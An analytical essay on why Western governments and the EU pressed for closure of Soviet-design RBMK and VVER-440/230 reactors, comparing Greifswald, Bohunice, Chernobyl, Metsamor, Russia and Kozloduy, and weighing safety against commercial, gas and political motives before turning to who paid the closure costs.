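When the Soviet Union broke up, 26 RBMKs and VVER-440/230s were running. The 11 outside Russia have all since closed, and foreign governments had pressed for each closure. The other 15 were in Russia, which has closed none of them on Western terms. Armenia restarted a VVER-440/230 in 1995 and still runs it. Bulgarians and Lithuanians could reasonably ask why their reactors were too dangerous to run when others of the same types, some of them older, stayed open.

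One explanation is that the EU made demands where it had the power to enforce them and used safety as a pretext. Another is that Western governments thought these reactors dangerous everywhere but could secure closures only in some countries. The list of closures alone is consistent with both, so choosing between them requires looking at what outsiders asked of each country, what they offered and which reactors they left alone.

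| Reactors | Type | Who demanded closure | What they offered | Promised date | Actual date or present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greifswald 1–4, East Germany | VVER-440/230 | Germany's own decision | Nothing | None | 1990 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | VVER-440/230 | EBRD, EU, Austria | A loan for Mochovce (refused), then EU membership and aid | 2006 and 2008 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 |
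| Chernobyl 1–3, Ukraine | RBMK | G7, EU | $500 million in grants and $1.8 billion mainly in loans | 2000 | Unit 2 stopped in 1991, Unit 1 in 1996, Unit 3 in 2000 |
| Metsamor 2, Armenia | VVER-440/230, modified for earthquakes | EU, Turkey, Azerbaijan | EU expertise and safety equipment | No binding date | Running, with an extension to 2036 under way |
| Kola 1–2 and Novovoronezh 3–4, Russia | VVER-440/230 | G7, through the EBRD | ECU 45 million for repairs | No date known | Kola 1 and 2 have licences to 2033 and 2034 |
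| Leningrad, Kursk and Smolensk, Russia | RBMK | G7, through the EBRD | ECU 30 million for repairs at Leningrad 1–2 | No date known | Four of 11 closed by early 2024 |

### Greifswald

East Germany's four VVER-440/230 reactors at Greifswald, which started up between 1974 and 1979, closed permanently in 1990. The last Soviet-design reactor in the east shut down that December, about ten weeks after German reunification.

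Germany's closure of its own Soviet-design reactors at Greifswald is good evidence that at least some of the fear was sincere. The closure could not hurt a foreign competitor, and Germany bore the loss itself. Germany had already given up this type of reactor when GRS, the German institute, pressed Bulgaria over the reactor vessel of Kozloduy's Unit 1.

But Germany gave up its newer Soviet reactors too. According to the World Nuclear Association, the government studied six later VVERs under construction and found that it could bring them up to Western standards at an acceptable cost. One of them, Greifswald 5, had started generating in April 1989. That November its emergency shutdown system failed a test, and several fuel elements were damaged before operators stopped the reactor by hand. No investor would risk seeking new licences for the six, and Germany had abandoned them all by early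 1991.

Germany was therefore stricter at home than the EU later was with Bulgaria and Slovakia, which kept their newer VVERs. In East Germany, licensing law and money evidently mattered as well as safety. Germany was also large and rich, so it could replace four old reactors much more easily than Lithuania could replace two.

### Bohunice V1

The two V1 units at Bohunice started up in 1978 and 1980. IAEA teams visited in 1990 and 1991, found problems with operating procedures and fire protection, and doubted that the plant should run for long. The owners responded with two rounds of improvements. The state utility reported spending about $67 million of its own on the first, in 1991–1993, and far more on the second, which ended in 1999. Engineers replaced the emergency cooling systems and modernised the controls, and Germany's Siemens did much of the work. Van Oudenaren reports that Western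 experts welcomed the second upgrade but did not think it removed the need to close the plant.

Austria pushed hardest for closure. When Slovakia announced closing dates for its reactors in September 1999, Austria argued for closing them in 2000. Van Oudenaren thinks some of Austria's statements were meant for Austrian voters. Austria let Slovakia's EU membership talks go ahead that December.

Austria opposed newer reactors as well as the oldest ones. It fought Slovakia's Mochovce plant, which has the later VVER-440/213, and the still newer Temelín plant in the Czech Republic. Austria may sincerely fear every reactor near its border, but because its opposition is so broad, its objections to Bohunice V1 are weak evidence of a problem specific to that type. The EU adopted only part of Austria's position, insisting on closing V1 but largely dropping its objections to Mochovce after further inspections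 and upgrades.

The V1 units supplied 20% of Slovakia's electricity, and the first closure caused bitterness. World Nuclear News' *EU accession brings early reactor closures* (2007) reports that the economy minister called it "one of the saddest days" for the country. Prime Minister Robert Fico respected the decision but accused the previous government of "energy treason". Each unit lost only about two years of its 30-year design life, while Kozloduy 3 and 4 lost four and six. The loss is much larger if the upgraded reactors could have run for decades more.

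The second unit stopped on the last day of 2008. Within days, the dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas. On 10 January 2009 Fico's government ordered the plant's staff to prepare the reactor to generate again, although the treaty's closing date had passed. Slovakia never reconnected it to the grid, and the staff went back to shutting it down. Bulgaria also faced an energy emergency, and its politicians were calling that month for Kozloduy 3 and 4 to restart, but those reactors stayed shut too.

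### Chernobyl

Ukraine was not a candidate for EU membership, yet it closed three RBMKs, the Chernobyl units that had kept running after the 1986 accident. Ukraine's parliament voted in August 1990 to close them by 1995. A turbine fire stopped Unit 2 in October 1991, but parliament suspended the closure decision in 1993.

After four years of negotiation with foreign governments, Ukraine again promised to close the Chernobyl plant by 2000, in a memorandum signed with the G7 and the European Commission in December 1995. The Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995) puts the aid offered in return at $500 million in grants and another $1.8 billion, mainly in loans. The grants alone were about twelve times what Lithuania had received in 1994. Unit 1 closed in November 1996 and Unit 3 in December 2000.

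This slightly weakens the claim that only applicants complied. Ukraine had reasons to close Chernobyl that did not apply to Russia's RBMKs at Kursk and Smolensk. Van Oudenaren calls Ukraine an intermediate case because it wanted to prove its Western credentials and improve its chances of joining the EU one day. Chernobyl was also the most notorious nuclear plant in the world, and Ukraine's parliament had wanted it closed before the G7 offered anything.

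Western lenders were prepared to help pay for two new Soviet-design reactors in order to get an old one closed. Ukraine planned to replace Chernobyl's electricity by completing two unfinished VVER-1000s, Khmelnitski 2 and Rovno 4. The EBRD approved $215 million towards the $1.48 billion project, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that one condition was confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently. Ukraine turned down the EBRD loan, largely because it would have had to raise electricity prices sharply. It kept Chernobyl closed and finished both reactors in 2004 with Russian credit and local bonds.

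Before 1995, Western governments insisted that the plant close early but gave little money for urgent repairs, and they treated Armenia the same way. Van Oudenaren calls this the worst available policy, since these were arguably the most unsafe plants in the former communist world. If governments had cared only about preventing an accident, they should have sent help there first. They may have feared that repairs would prolong the reactors' lives, as happened elsewhere. In the meantime, people near the plants had less protection.

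### Metsamor

The Metsamor plant stands about 30 kilometres west of Yerevan, Armenia's capital, in an area prone to earthquakes. Its two reactors are VVER-440/230s that Soviet designers strengthened for the site. Both survived a major earthquake in December 1988, but the authorities closed them in 1989 as a precaution against another. Armenia then ran severely short of electricity. It decided in 1993 to restart the second unit and did so in 1995 with Russian help.

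Western governments mostly ignored Armenia's appeals for help with its energy shortage until it was obviously going to restart its reactor. In a joint statement of March 1996, the French and German safety institutes condemned the restart. They listed it with Bulgaria's restart of Kozloduy 1 and Slovakia's refusal of the Mochovce loan as the three decisions they most regretted. The institutes could not grant or withhold EU membership, and they judged Armenia, which had no prospect of joining, the same way as Bulgaria and Slovakia.

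The EU's later record is less consistent. According to the European Court of Auditors' *International nuclear safety cooperation* (2026), the Commission concluded in 2008 that Armenia's Metsamor plant could never fully meet international standards. It wanted the plant closed as soon as possible and intended to pay only for the most urgent improvements until then. Yet between 2014 and 2024 it allocated more than €15 million to the plant or its regulator for upgrades and for extending the reactor's life. Some of this paid for mobile diesel generators to power safety systems in an emergency. EU rules at the time did not allow the Commission to supply equipment to a plant's operator, so Armenia's regulator formally owned the generators, although they were designed specifically for Metsamor. The auditors concluded that the Commission had in effect contradicted its own aim, but acknowledged that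 closure was Armenia's decision.

Closure now looks further away than it did in 2008. The reactor supplies roughly a third of Armenia's electricity, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is helping to modernise it to run until 2036. Digges (2026), in *Armenia reconsiders nuclear future as Rosatom offers replacement for aging Soviet reactor*, reports that officials are also studying an extension to 2046. On 9 November a government minister said the plant would run until at least 2035, according to Horizon's *Armenia's nuclear power plant to remain operational until at least 2035* (2026). New investment, some of it in AI facilities, has made an electricity shortage likely where a surplus had been expected.

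Azerbaijan, which fought Armenia for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, also wants the plant closed. In August 2026 its president, Ilham Aliyev, called it outdated and a potential danger to the whole region. He also offered to sell Armenia electricity and said Azerbaijani specialists had already chosen sites there for the pylons. *The Armenian Nuclear Power Plant Must Sooner or Later Be Closed* (2026), in the Armenian regional newspaper Syuniac Yerkir, objected that IAEA experts had found no danger on their last visit. Russia's foreign ministry replied that closing the plant would make Armenia more dependent on other countries for energy, according to APA's *Russian Foreign Ministry* (2026). Azerbaijan and Russia both had a financial interest in whether the plant closed, since Azerbaijan hoped to sell electricity and Russia's Rosatom earns money from keeping the reactor running.

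Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, did not dispute that the plant must close one day. He said treaties Armenia had signed before he took office already provided for this, according to ARKA's *Armenian Prime Minister Responds to Aliyev's Remarks* (2026). But a promise to close a reactor at the end of its life has little force when its owner can keep extending that life.

### Russia

Russia accepted conditions much like Bulgaria's. In return for help from the Nuclear Safety Account, it agreed to stop operating its first-generation reactors, according to Van Oudenaren. It also agreed not to restart Kursk 1, an RBMK, without an adequate safety assessment. The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan* put the funding at ECU 76 million, with about 45 million for the VVER-440/230s at Kola and Novovoronezh and 30 million for the two oldest RBMKs at the Leningrad plant near St Petersburg.

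Van Oudenaren dates the agreement to 1993, but Alimov (2005), who covered the Kola plant for Bellona, puts it in the mid-1990s. The newspaper expected the full sum to be available only from 1997, which also suggests a later date. Either way, the Russian authorities received the money and then refused to carry out the agreement.

Russia was able to refuse to close its reactors. The aid was tiny compared with what its nuclear industry needed, and the two sides had completely different plans for the industry's future. Russia had designed these reactors and made their fuel, so it could run them without Western help. It had also become a partner at the G7's summits, including the 1996 Moscow meeting, which dropped the demand to phase out whole reactor types. Two years later, the EU's auditors found that the Commission had not agreed with the recipients of its aid on which Russian reactors should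 close, according to an extract published by WISE.

Russia then extended the reactors' lives. Kola 1 and 2, in the Arctic north-west, were due to retire in 2003 and 2004 after 30 years. The regulator let them continue without the environmental assessment that Russian law required. Regional prosecutors sent the case to Moscow in November 2005, but the extensions stood. By 2011 Russia had extended the lives of 16 reactors, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Second life* (2011) explains that the aim was to avoid a power shortage before new ones were ready. Kola 1 and 2 now have licences to 2033 and 2034, when they will be 60 years old, according to World Nuclear News' *Last of four Kola units gets extended operation licence*. Kola 1 is older than any of the eight reactors that closed as a condition of EU membership.

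Foreign governments that could not get the reactors closed helped to repair them instead. Rosenergoatom, the plants' operator, said in 2005 that international programmes had covered 15.3% of the cost of modernising Kola, with 4% coming from Norway. Officials from Kola and Rosenergoatom admitted that about 70% of their spending on modernisation to extend the reactors' lives went on meeting current safety rules. The head of technical support at Kola said the plant had not met those rules before. This supports the Western view of the reactors' original condition, but also shows that money could correct many of the faults.

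Russia has retired some of its oldest reactors on its own schedule, after about 45 years of service. Leningrad 1, an RBMK, shut down in December 2018, and three more RBMKs had followed by early 2024. Russia's other seven RBMKs were still running in 2025. Novovoronezh 3, a VVER-440/230, closed at the end of 2016.

### Did the demands follow danger or leverage?

Whether a country closed its reactors clearly depended on how much leverage the West had over it. The three countries that needed the EU's consent to join closed all eight of their reactors of these types. Ukraine closed Chernobyl in return for a large sum of money and the hope of closer ties. Armenia and Russia kept their reactors. This pattern shows only which governments had to comply. To prove bad faith, one would also have to show that Western governments did not really believe the reactors were dangerous, or would have ignored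 the danger if they had not seen an advantage in closing them.

The order of events counts against that charge. Western governments singled out the RBMK and the VVER-440/230 in the early 1990s, years before the EU made closure a condition of membership. They also asked Russia to close its reactors when they had little power over it, which would have made little sense if the aim had been to exploit applicants. In 2008, the Commission still wanted Metsamor closed.

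The best test is to compare reactors within the same applicant country. Kozloduy 4 and Kozloduy 5 stood on the same site, belonged to the same state and sold electricity in the same market. The EU demanded the closure of Unit 4, a VVER-440/230, but lent money to modernise Unit 5, a VVER-1000. In Slovakia it required Bohunice V1 to close but let the VVER-440/213s next door keep running. The Czech Republic and Hungary joined in 2004 with only later VVERs, and the EU did not make them close any. Reactor type can explain why the EU treated reactors in the same country differently, but leverage cannot, because the EU had the same leverage over each of them.

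This also counts against the suspicion that the EU wanted to remove competing electricity. Kozloduy 5 and 6 can generate more power than the four older units together and had much longer left to run, so a competitor would have had more reason to want them closed. A company could still have had a narrower commercial motive, since it could lose nothing when an old reactor closed and hope to win work on a newer one.

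Critics have a stronger case when they complain that the EU was stricter with applicants. It may have judged the reactors alike, but it did not press every owner equally hard. It required Bulgaria to close Kozloduy 3 and 4 despite their good reviews, yet it helped pay to keep a reactor of the same basic type running longer in an earthquake zone in Armenia. There is a sound safety argument for the Armenian aid, because a reactor that is going to run anyway should at least have emergency generators. But the same argument would have applied to Kozloduy 3 and 4 if Bulgaria had been free to refuse to close them. Bulgarians were right that the EU treated the two countries differently because it had more power over Bulgaria.

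Even equal treatment across countries would not have settled whether Kozloduy 3 and 4 had to close. Western governments judged whole types of reactor, and a sincere judgement about a type can be wrong about two heavily rebuilt examples. Russia's refusal to close Kola does not show that Kola was safe, and it gives no reason to think that Kozloduy was. The comparison does undermine the idea that the EU invented the danger to gain power over applicants, because Germany had closed the same type at home and Western governments had objected to it in countries they could not control.

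## Who stood to gain from closure, and does that explain the demands?

Critics of the closures pointed to several groups that stood to gain: power companies that competed with the old reactors, firms that repair and build reactors, sellers of Russian gas, and politicians who opposed nuclear power. All of them had something to hope for. But almost any large decision benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary is not enough to show a hidden motive. Four questions help to judge each charge:

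- Did the government making the demand gain from closure, or expect to?
- Would it have made the demand without that gain?
- Did it treat similar reactors alike?
- Did it bear any of the cost itself?

The most important question is whether the demand for closure would have come even without any prospect of gain. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the 1990s without that prospect. The best evidence comes from cases where the gain was missing, such as Germany's closure of its own reactors at Greifswald. The EU's heavy spending on the closures is weaker evidence, because people also spend money in the hope of earning more.

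A critic also has to say who gained. The EU had 15 members when it negotiated the closing dates, and three of the G7 countries were outside Europe. Even if a company in one country profited, the critic has to show how its hope of profit influenced the governments that made the demand.

### Rival power producers

Some Lithuanian media claimed that the EU feared competition from Ignalina's cheap electricity. Elliott and Cook report the claim and cite a website that listed and rebutted "Ignalina myths", so they knew it partly through its opponents. They connect it with a 2002 estimate that the plant could generate power for 6.56 Lithuanian cents per kilowatt-hour, or 1.9 euro cents at the fixed rate of 3.4528 litas to the euro. Wholesale electricity in Britain cost about 2 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2004, or 3 euro cents, so by that estimate Ignalina's was about a third cheaper.

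Lithuanians were paying much less for electricity than the British, although Elliott and Cook mistakenly describe Lithuanian prices as high. They convert the national tariff of 5.4 euro cents into 7.7 pence and compare it with about 6 pence in Britain, but at the exchange rates of the time it was only about 3.7 pence. The lower price makes the belief in a cheap competitor easier to understand.

The 6.56-cent figure apparently left out or understated the costs of building the plant, treating its waste and dismantling it. Elliott and Cook put British nuclear power at 4 to 6 pence, or roughly 6 to 9 euro cents, including such costs. Ignalina had saved almost nothing for dismantling.

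These omissions make the figure a poor guide to what Ignalina's electricity cost Lithuania, but competitors would still have had reason to worry about the plant's prices. The Soviet Union had already paid for construction, so the plant did not need to recover that money from its customers. A plant can also charge less if it doesn't set money aside for dismantling.

The simpler reason the charge fails is that Ignalina could not deliver power to western Europe when the EU was demanding its closure. Soviet engineers had designed Lithuania's transmission lines to connect it with Russia, and in 2004 links to Poland and Finland were still only plans, according to Elliott and Cook. The plant exported 42% of its output in 1989, according to World Nuclear News' *Lithuania shuts Ignalina plant*. The Brussels Times' *Lithuanian energy independence* puts the country's exports in 2003 at 12 terawatt-hours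 (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). Without western lines, these exports had to go to neighbours on the old Soviet grid.

The links took a long time to arrive. The Electricity Forum's *Reactor shutdown opens door to Russia plans* cited an EU study's estimate that a cable to Sweden would take eight years and a connection to Poland ten. Arvydas Sekmokas, the energy minister when Unit 2 closed, told Bakaitė that Germany had even promised Lithuania electricity, although it was not clear how it would get there.

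The EU was going to pay part of the cost of connecting Lithuania to the Polish network, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes nuclear no*. Sweden, at the other end of the planned cable, had spent millions of euros on better safety systems for Ignalina's Unit 2, the Financial Times reported. Governments trying to keep a competitor out of their market would hardly have paid to connect it or make its reactor safer. A far-sighted power company might have wanted Ignalina closed before anyone built the lines, but opposing the lines would have been much cheaper.

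Foreign electricity producers did eventually gain a customer in Lithuania. In 2024 the country's net imports were 5.4 TWh, half of its consumption, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Lithuania*. But the G7 had called for the early closure of high-risk reactors long before that, and three of its members, the United States, Canada and Japan, could never have sold Lithuania electricity.

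Bulgaria is a better case for the critics because it sold power to an EU member. OCCRP's *Bulgaria Losing Power* (2007), by a network of investigative journalists, puts Bulgaria's exports at about 7.5 TWh, with half going to Greece, a third to Serbia, and the rest to Romania and Macedonia. Over the previous decade, Bulgaria had covered between 50% and 90% of its neighbours' electricity shortfall. Greek power producers could in theory have charged more once Kozloduy 3 and 4 shut down.

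According to Kuoppamäki, however, Greece and Macedonia both complained about losing the supply. Whatever Greek generators hoped for, the country needed the electricity. The two Greek members of the European Parliament who objected in 2006 to keeping the reactors open were therefore backing a policy that would make power scarcer at home, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

Romania and Bosnia-Herzegovina, the other regular electricity exporters in south-eastern Europe, had the most obvious opportunity to gain from closure. Neither was in the EU when Bulgaria accepted the closing dates, so neither could make closure a condition of Bulgaria's entry. Romania was also one of Kozloduy's customers.

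The Czech power company ČEZ is a more plausible suspect inside the EU. By 2006 it ran the coal-fired plant at Varna, on Bulgaria's coast, which might sell more electricity after the closures. But the Czech Republic was still a candidate for membership in 1999, when the Commission obtained Bulgaria's promise to close the reactors. ČEZ also owned the companies that supplied electricity to Sofia and Pleven. They had to buy it from NEK, the Bulgarian state company, which was asking for higher prices.

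The Commission knew that closure might hurt the region. In November 2006 Bulgaria's energy minister, Rumen Ovcharov, warned it in a letter that exports would suffer and shortages could follow. Commissioner Piebalgs answered that there was enough generating capacity to prevent blackouts, according to The Heren Reports' *EU will not budge on Bulgarian nuclear closure* (2006). He was prepared to risk tighter supplies in both Greece and Bulgaria.

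The closures did not drive Bulgaria out of the electricity export market, if that was the aim. OCCRP expected the country to become a net importer within the year, but Bulgaria still had net exports of almost 6 TWh in 2019, according to GRS's *Nuclear Energy in Bulgaria* (2023). Its remaining reactors, which the EU had helped modernise, provided much of its power.

### Reactor builders

The evidence of commercial motives is much better for the companies that repair and build reactors, because officials talked about those motives at the time. When the G7 met in Munich in July 1992, its members disagreed over who should control a nuclear safety programme that would start with about $700 million. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany wanted one fund, run by the EBRD. The United States, Canada and Japan wanted to deal directly with each recipient. The Independent's *The G7 Summit* (1992) reports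 that members of European delegations said the three countries expected direct dealing to improve their own companies' chances of major contracts.

Savill (1992), in *G7 Meeting in Munich*, wrote that the Americans wanted business for Westinghouse and the French hoped the contracts would go to Framatome. A European official described "a thinly veiled agenda of commercial competition and greed" and said, "It's all a question of conquering markets." The official joked that the cloud from Chernobyl "always stops at the French border" and exempted only the Germans, who were "really genuinely scared".

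This is damaging testimony from someone close to the negotiations, but it is also an anonymous complaint by a European about a dispute the Americans had just won, since the final agreement denied the EBRD sole control of the fund. Another remark in the same report complicates the commercial explanation. A European official said there was a genuine need for a fund to handle emergencies in places such as Kozloduy, because "nobody wants to go there". Companies competing for profitable work were apparently not eager to work at the plant that Western governments feared most.

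The officials were quarrelling over contracts to make reactors safer, and companies hoping to do that work needed the reactors to stay open. The G7 had not yet made aid conditional on closure.

The plan Siemens drew up before the G-7 summit shows that a vendor's interest lay in upgrading Soviet-design reactors, not closing them. Nuclear Monitor's *Siemens G-7 plan* (1992), published by the anti-nuclear group WISE and drawing on the trade press, reports that Siemens wanted at least 4 billion German marks ($2.5 billion) from the West to upgrade VVERs. These included first-generation VVER-440s, the type at Kozloduy 1–4 and Bohunice V1, which the EU later had closed.

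For the RBMK, by contrast, Siemens proposed closing the reactors one after another and asked for no money to upgrade them, because people in the industry considered them more dangerous. Siemens and the German environment ministry also wanted to finish 17 VVER-1000s that were under construction and use their electricity to replace the RBMKs' output, a plan that tied closure to new business.

Western companies expected to gain from such a programme. A G7 diplomat said the proposals would ensure that the money "will flow back to their vendors". IAEA officials admitted that the work would appeal to American and European firms short of orders at home. But Siemens estimated that half to two-thirds of the money for upgrades could go to companies in the East.

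A reactor company could therefore gain or lose from a closure, depending on the work it hoped to get.

| Work | Effect of closing the old reactors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading the old reactors | Ends the work | Siemens did much of the upgrade at Bohunice V1, which then closed |
| Modernising newer reactors | Makes the country more dependent on them | Euratom agreed to lend €212.5 million for Kozloduy 5 and 6 |
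| Finishing abandoned reactors | Strengthens the case for finishing them | Russian credit helped to finish two in Ukraine; Slovakia chose Russian and Czech finance for Mochovce |
| Building new reactors | Leaves a gap to fill | No Western-designed replacement has been built in Lithuania, Bulgaria or Slovakia |

Elliott and Cook suggested that the EU might be helping the nuclear lobby, "consciously or unconsciously", by forcing countries to close reactors that the industry would be delighted to replace. The industry may plausibly have hoped for this, but they offer no evidence that it influenced the EU. Western companies had little success for many years. GE Hitachi was going to build a new plant in Lithuania, but the project never went ahead.

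To replace the lost electricity, Bulgaria first turned to Russia and resumed work at Belene, a site on the Danube where construction had stopped in the early 1990s. The project used Russian reactors, according to Economic.bg's *The Belene nuclear power plant's drama is getting a new chapter*. Belene would have produced about 15 TWh a year, largely for export, the World Nuclear Association notes. Prime Minister Boyko Borisov's government later abandoned the project because Bulgaria could not afford it, and proposed a seventh unit at Kozloduy instead, according to the Bulgarian Presidency's *Prime Minister Boyko Borisov informed President Rosen Plevneliev of the Government's decision*. Bulgaria began looking for a way to build Belene again in 2018 and gave up again in 2023.

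### Westinghouse at Kozloduy

Westinghouse, one of the companies named at Munich, now hopes to build two reactors at Kozloduy. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Bulgaria*, the country's parliament voted 112 to 45 to negotiate with the US government for one AP1000, Westinghouse's large pressurized water reactor, and the cabinet approved two in October 2023. Westinghouse signed a ten-year contract in December 2022 to supply fuel for Kozloduy 5.

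The new units, 7 and 8, would have a capacity of 2,300 megawatts, compared with 1,760 for the four that closed. World Nuclear News' *Bulgaria's planned AP1000s 'strategic bilateral priority'* (2026) reports that Westinghouse and the South Korean builder Hyundai signed an engineering contract in November 2024, and that Bulgaria has discussed loans from American export banks. Three of Kozloduy's old customers, Greece, Serbia and North Macedonia, would like long-term supply contracts, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Greece, Serbia, North Macedonia interested in supply from new reactors in Kozloduy* (2023).

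The project is still some way from a firm order. The official aim is to start the reactors in 2035 and 2037, but Bulgaria has yet to make several decisions on investment, contracts and finance, according to the World Nuclear Association. Mediapool wrote in May 2026 that Kozloduy could have new units in 2037 at the earliest. In September, its *Проектът за новите реактори "олекна" с близо 319 млн. евро* reported that the project company's capital had been cut by about €319 million and that two directors had left. By 1 October, Bulgaria had still not formally notified the European Commission of its plans, and construction cannot begin without the Commission's reply, according to the business news site Investor.bg.

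According to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse to conduct key study for AP1000 in Slovakia* (2026), Westinghouse also agreed in October 2026 to carry out a six-month study for an AP1000 at Bohunice in Slovakia, partly funded by a US State Department grant. Two later VVERs still run there beside the closed V1 units. Prime Minister Robert Fico, who had once called the agreement to close the V1 reactors "energy treason", attended the signing. Slovakia aims to finish the new unit by 2040.

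An American company may gain from the closures, but so late that the gain is very weak evidence of why Western governments demanded them. Critics can reasonably point out that the company wanted eastern business in 1992 and may eventually replace reactors those governments wanted closed. But anyone who planned this in 1999 would have had to expect Bulgaria to choose Russian reactors first, fail to build them and then turn away from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. They would also have had to wait at least 36 years for the first new reactor to run. In the meantime the EU arranged a loan to modernise Kozloduy 5 and 6, and Bulgaria now plans to run those reactors for 60 years, which reduces the need for new ones.

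The EU made closure a condition of membership, but the companies likely to gain come from countries that had no vote on Bulgaria's entry. Westinghouse is American, Hyundai is South Korean and the engineers advising Bulgaria on the project are Canadian. Framatome and Siemens, the European companies with the most obvious connection to EU governments, are not building the reactors. A letter from the 1990s in which a company lobbied for closure would be much stronger evidence of a commercial motive than an engineering contract from 2024.

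### Russian gas

Lithuanian politicians who worried about Russia mostly thought Russia would profit from the EU's decision, not that Russia had caused it. President Adamkus told the Financial Times in 2008 that Lithuania was becoming "an energy-isolated island" and spoke of a Russian monopoly. Years earlier, *Europe yes nuclear no* had said that most of Lithuania's energy imports would come from Russia after Ignalina closed, and gas-fired power stations were one of the more conventional replacements for the plant.

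Russia gained a larger gas market in Lithuania. But the EU demanded the closure, so Russia's gain could explain it only if Russia had influenced the EU. Russia's nuclear industry worked against closures. Its engineers defended the restart of Kozloduy 1 and certified Units 3 and 4 as a new model, and every closure removed a reactor that used Russian technology. Auštrevičius, who negotiated for Lithuania, told Bakaitė that Moscow was apparently not thinking about the subject, because Vladimir Putin was busy consolidating power and EU enlargement was a secondary issue.

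Western Europe's interest in Russian gas was, if anything, a reason to keep the reactors open. Elliott and Cook explain that the late Soviet Union saved its oil and gas for export to the West to earn foreign currency, and built nuclear plants in places like Lithuania to supply electricity at home. As North Sea output approached its peak, the EU wanted more of this gas. Elliott and Cook connect that interest with the EU's efforts to patch up the reactors after the Soviet collapse. Closing Ignalina added to demand for the same gas.

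Gas cannot explain the demand on Bulgaria either. Gas provides only about 5% of the country's electricity, according to GRS, while power stations burning lignite, a soft brown coal, supply around 40%. Bulgaria long bought most of its gas from Russia, but it had little need for gas to replace Kozloduy.

Ignalina's closure later gave Russia's nuclear industry an opportunity. Russia and Belarus both planned reactors that could replace the lost electricity, according to The Electricity Forum, and Belarus wanted Rosatom to build its first plant near the Lithuanian border. Viktoras Ševaldinas, the director of Ignalina, thought Russia would build faster than Lithuania because it had already chosen a reactor. This was a poor result for EU governments, which faced the prospect of new reactors just outside their borders and had far less influence over the owners.

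### Governments that opposed nuclear power

Some EU governments had a political motive for demanding closure. A government with anti-nuclear voters can press another country to close reactors, which most of its voters will hardly notice, instead of closing its own and losing money and electricity. In a 2003 survey for the European Commission, cited by Elliott and Cook, 67% supported renewable energy and only 3% supported nuclear power. Austria took a leading role in EU efforts to close Kozloduy 3 and 4, according to Oxford Business Group's *Nuclear Plants Debated as Energy Links Strengthen*. Around the time of the 1999 negotiations, Germany decided to phase out its own nuclear plants.

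The most striking evidence is a remark that Elektor, an electronics magazine, attributes to Günter Verheugen, the EU commissioner who handled the membership negotiations. During the talks with Lithuania, he reportedly said that "whether the plant is safe or unsafe is not the matter under discussion" and that any solution other than closure would be "politically impossible". The quotation is second-hand, and the article misdates the closure of Ignalina's first unit by about three years, so it may be unreliable. If Verheugen did say this, he admitted that politics limited what he could offer. He may have meant that anti-nuclear governments would block Lithuania's entry, or only that the EU had already settled the safety question and would not reopen it.

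Anti-nuclear governments were also more patient with their own reactors. Elliott and Cook observe that Germany and Belgium had chosen fairly slow phase-outs and that Sweden was moving slowly for fear of power shortages, so a quick closure in Lithuania might look unfair. These governments could reply that their own reactors were not RBMKs. That is a sound argument about safety, but it was still politically convenient for them to have another country close its plant first.

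Opposition to nuclear power cannot fully explain the demands, because many of those making them supported nuclear power. France got about 75% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Loyola de Palacio, the EU's energy commissioner, said in 2003 that nuclear power was "unavoidable in Europe" if the EU was to meet its climate commitments. At the time, the Commission was holding Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to their closing dates.

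Any member could block a candidate's entry, so a determined minority might have been able to force closures. Austria opposed Mochovce and Temelín as well as Bohunice V1, but of the three the EU required only V1 to close. Political opposition probably made the EU more insistent, and may have brought the closure dates forward, but it did not determine which reactors had to close.

### Mixed motives and real danger

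Self-interest and fear of an accident sometimes went together. In April 1992 Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, told the Japanese nuclear industry that "we must protect Western nuclear investment" by preventing a catastrophe in the East. Another Chernobyl would destroy public confidence in nuclear power and cost Western companies a great deal. Töpfer's motive was openly commercial, but it makes sense only if he thought such an accident could happen. It also explains why supporters of nuclear power could want the worst reactors closed as much as its opponents did.

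A demand for closure is weaker evidence of danger when the government making it stands to gain. In an invented example, a government with nothing to gain demands the closure of 90% of dangerous reactors and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so its demand is nine times as likely if the reactor is dangerous. A government that profits from closure demands it for 90% of dangerous reactors and 60% of safe ones, so its demand is only one and a half times as likely if the reactor is dangerous. Both demands are evidence of danger, but the second is much weaker. Discovering a hidden interest is therefore a reason to give a demand less weight, but not a reason to believe that the reactor is safe.

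Statements by the plants' owners and directors need to be checked for self-interest just as the Commission's do. Kozloduy's operator earned money from exports, Ignalina's staff had jobs to lose, and the Russian designers had a reputation and a business to protect.

How much these motives matter depends on the other evidence. In 1991 nobody had to take a Western government's word for the condition of the VVER-440/230s, because IAEA inspectors had listed about 1,300 shortcomings. The agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. By late 2003, however, inspectors had reported favourably on the rebuilt reactors at Kozloduy 3 and 4, and the Commission insisted on closure without answering them in detail. The Commission was asking Bulgarians to trust its judgement, and they could reasonably ask what other motives might be behind it.

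## Did the EU pay what closure cost?

The EU paid part of the cost of the closures it demanded. It began paying in 1999, and its aid to Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia was due to reach €3.8 billion by 2020, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). About €3 billion of that was for dismantling the eight reactors, roughly half of what the three governments then expected the work to cost. Most of the rest went to power stations, grids and energy saving.

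The EU never set its aid as a share of an agreed closure cost for each country. In its 2009 paper on Kozloduy, the European Commission called the aid to Bulgaria an expression of solidarity, "not based on a specific proportion of the estimated costs". Because there was no agreed total, each side could later count the costs that suited its argument.

### Three different costs

The first cost is dismantling, which means removing the fuel, taking the plant apart and dealing with the waste. Every reactor needs this eventually, but early closure brings the work forward and leaves the operator fewer years to save for it.

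The second is replacing the electricity, by building or upgrading other power stations, importing power, or using less. The third is lost income from exports and jobs. Early closure causes both, but only for the years the reactors would otherwise have run.

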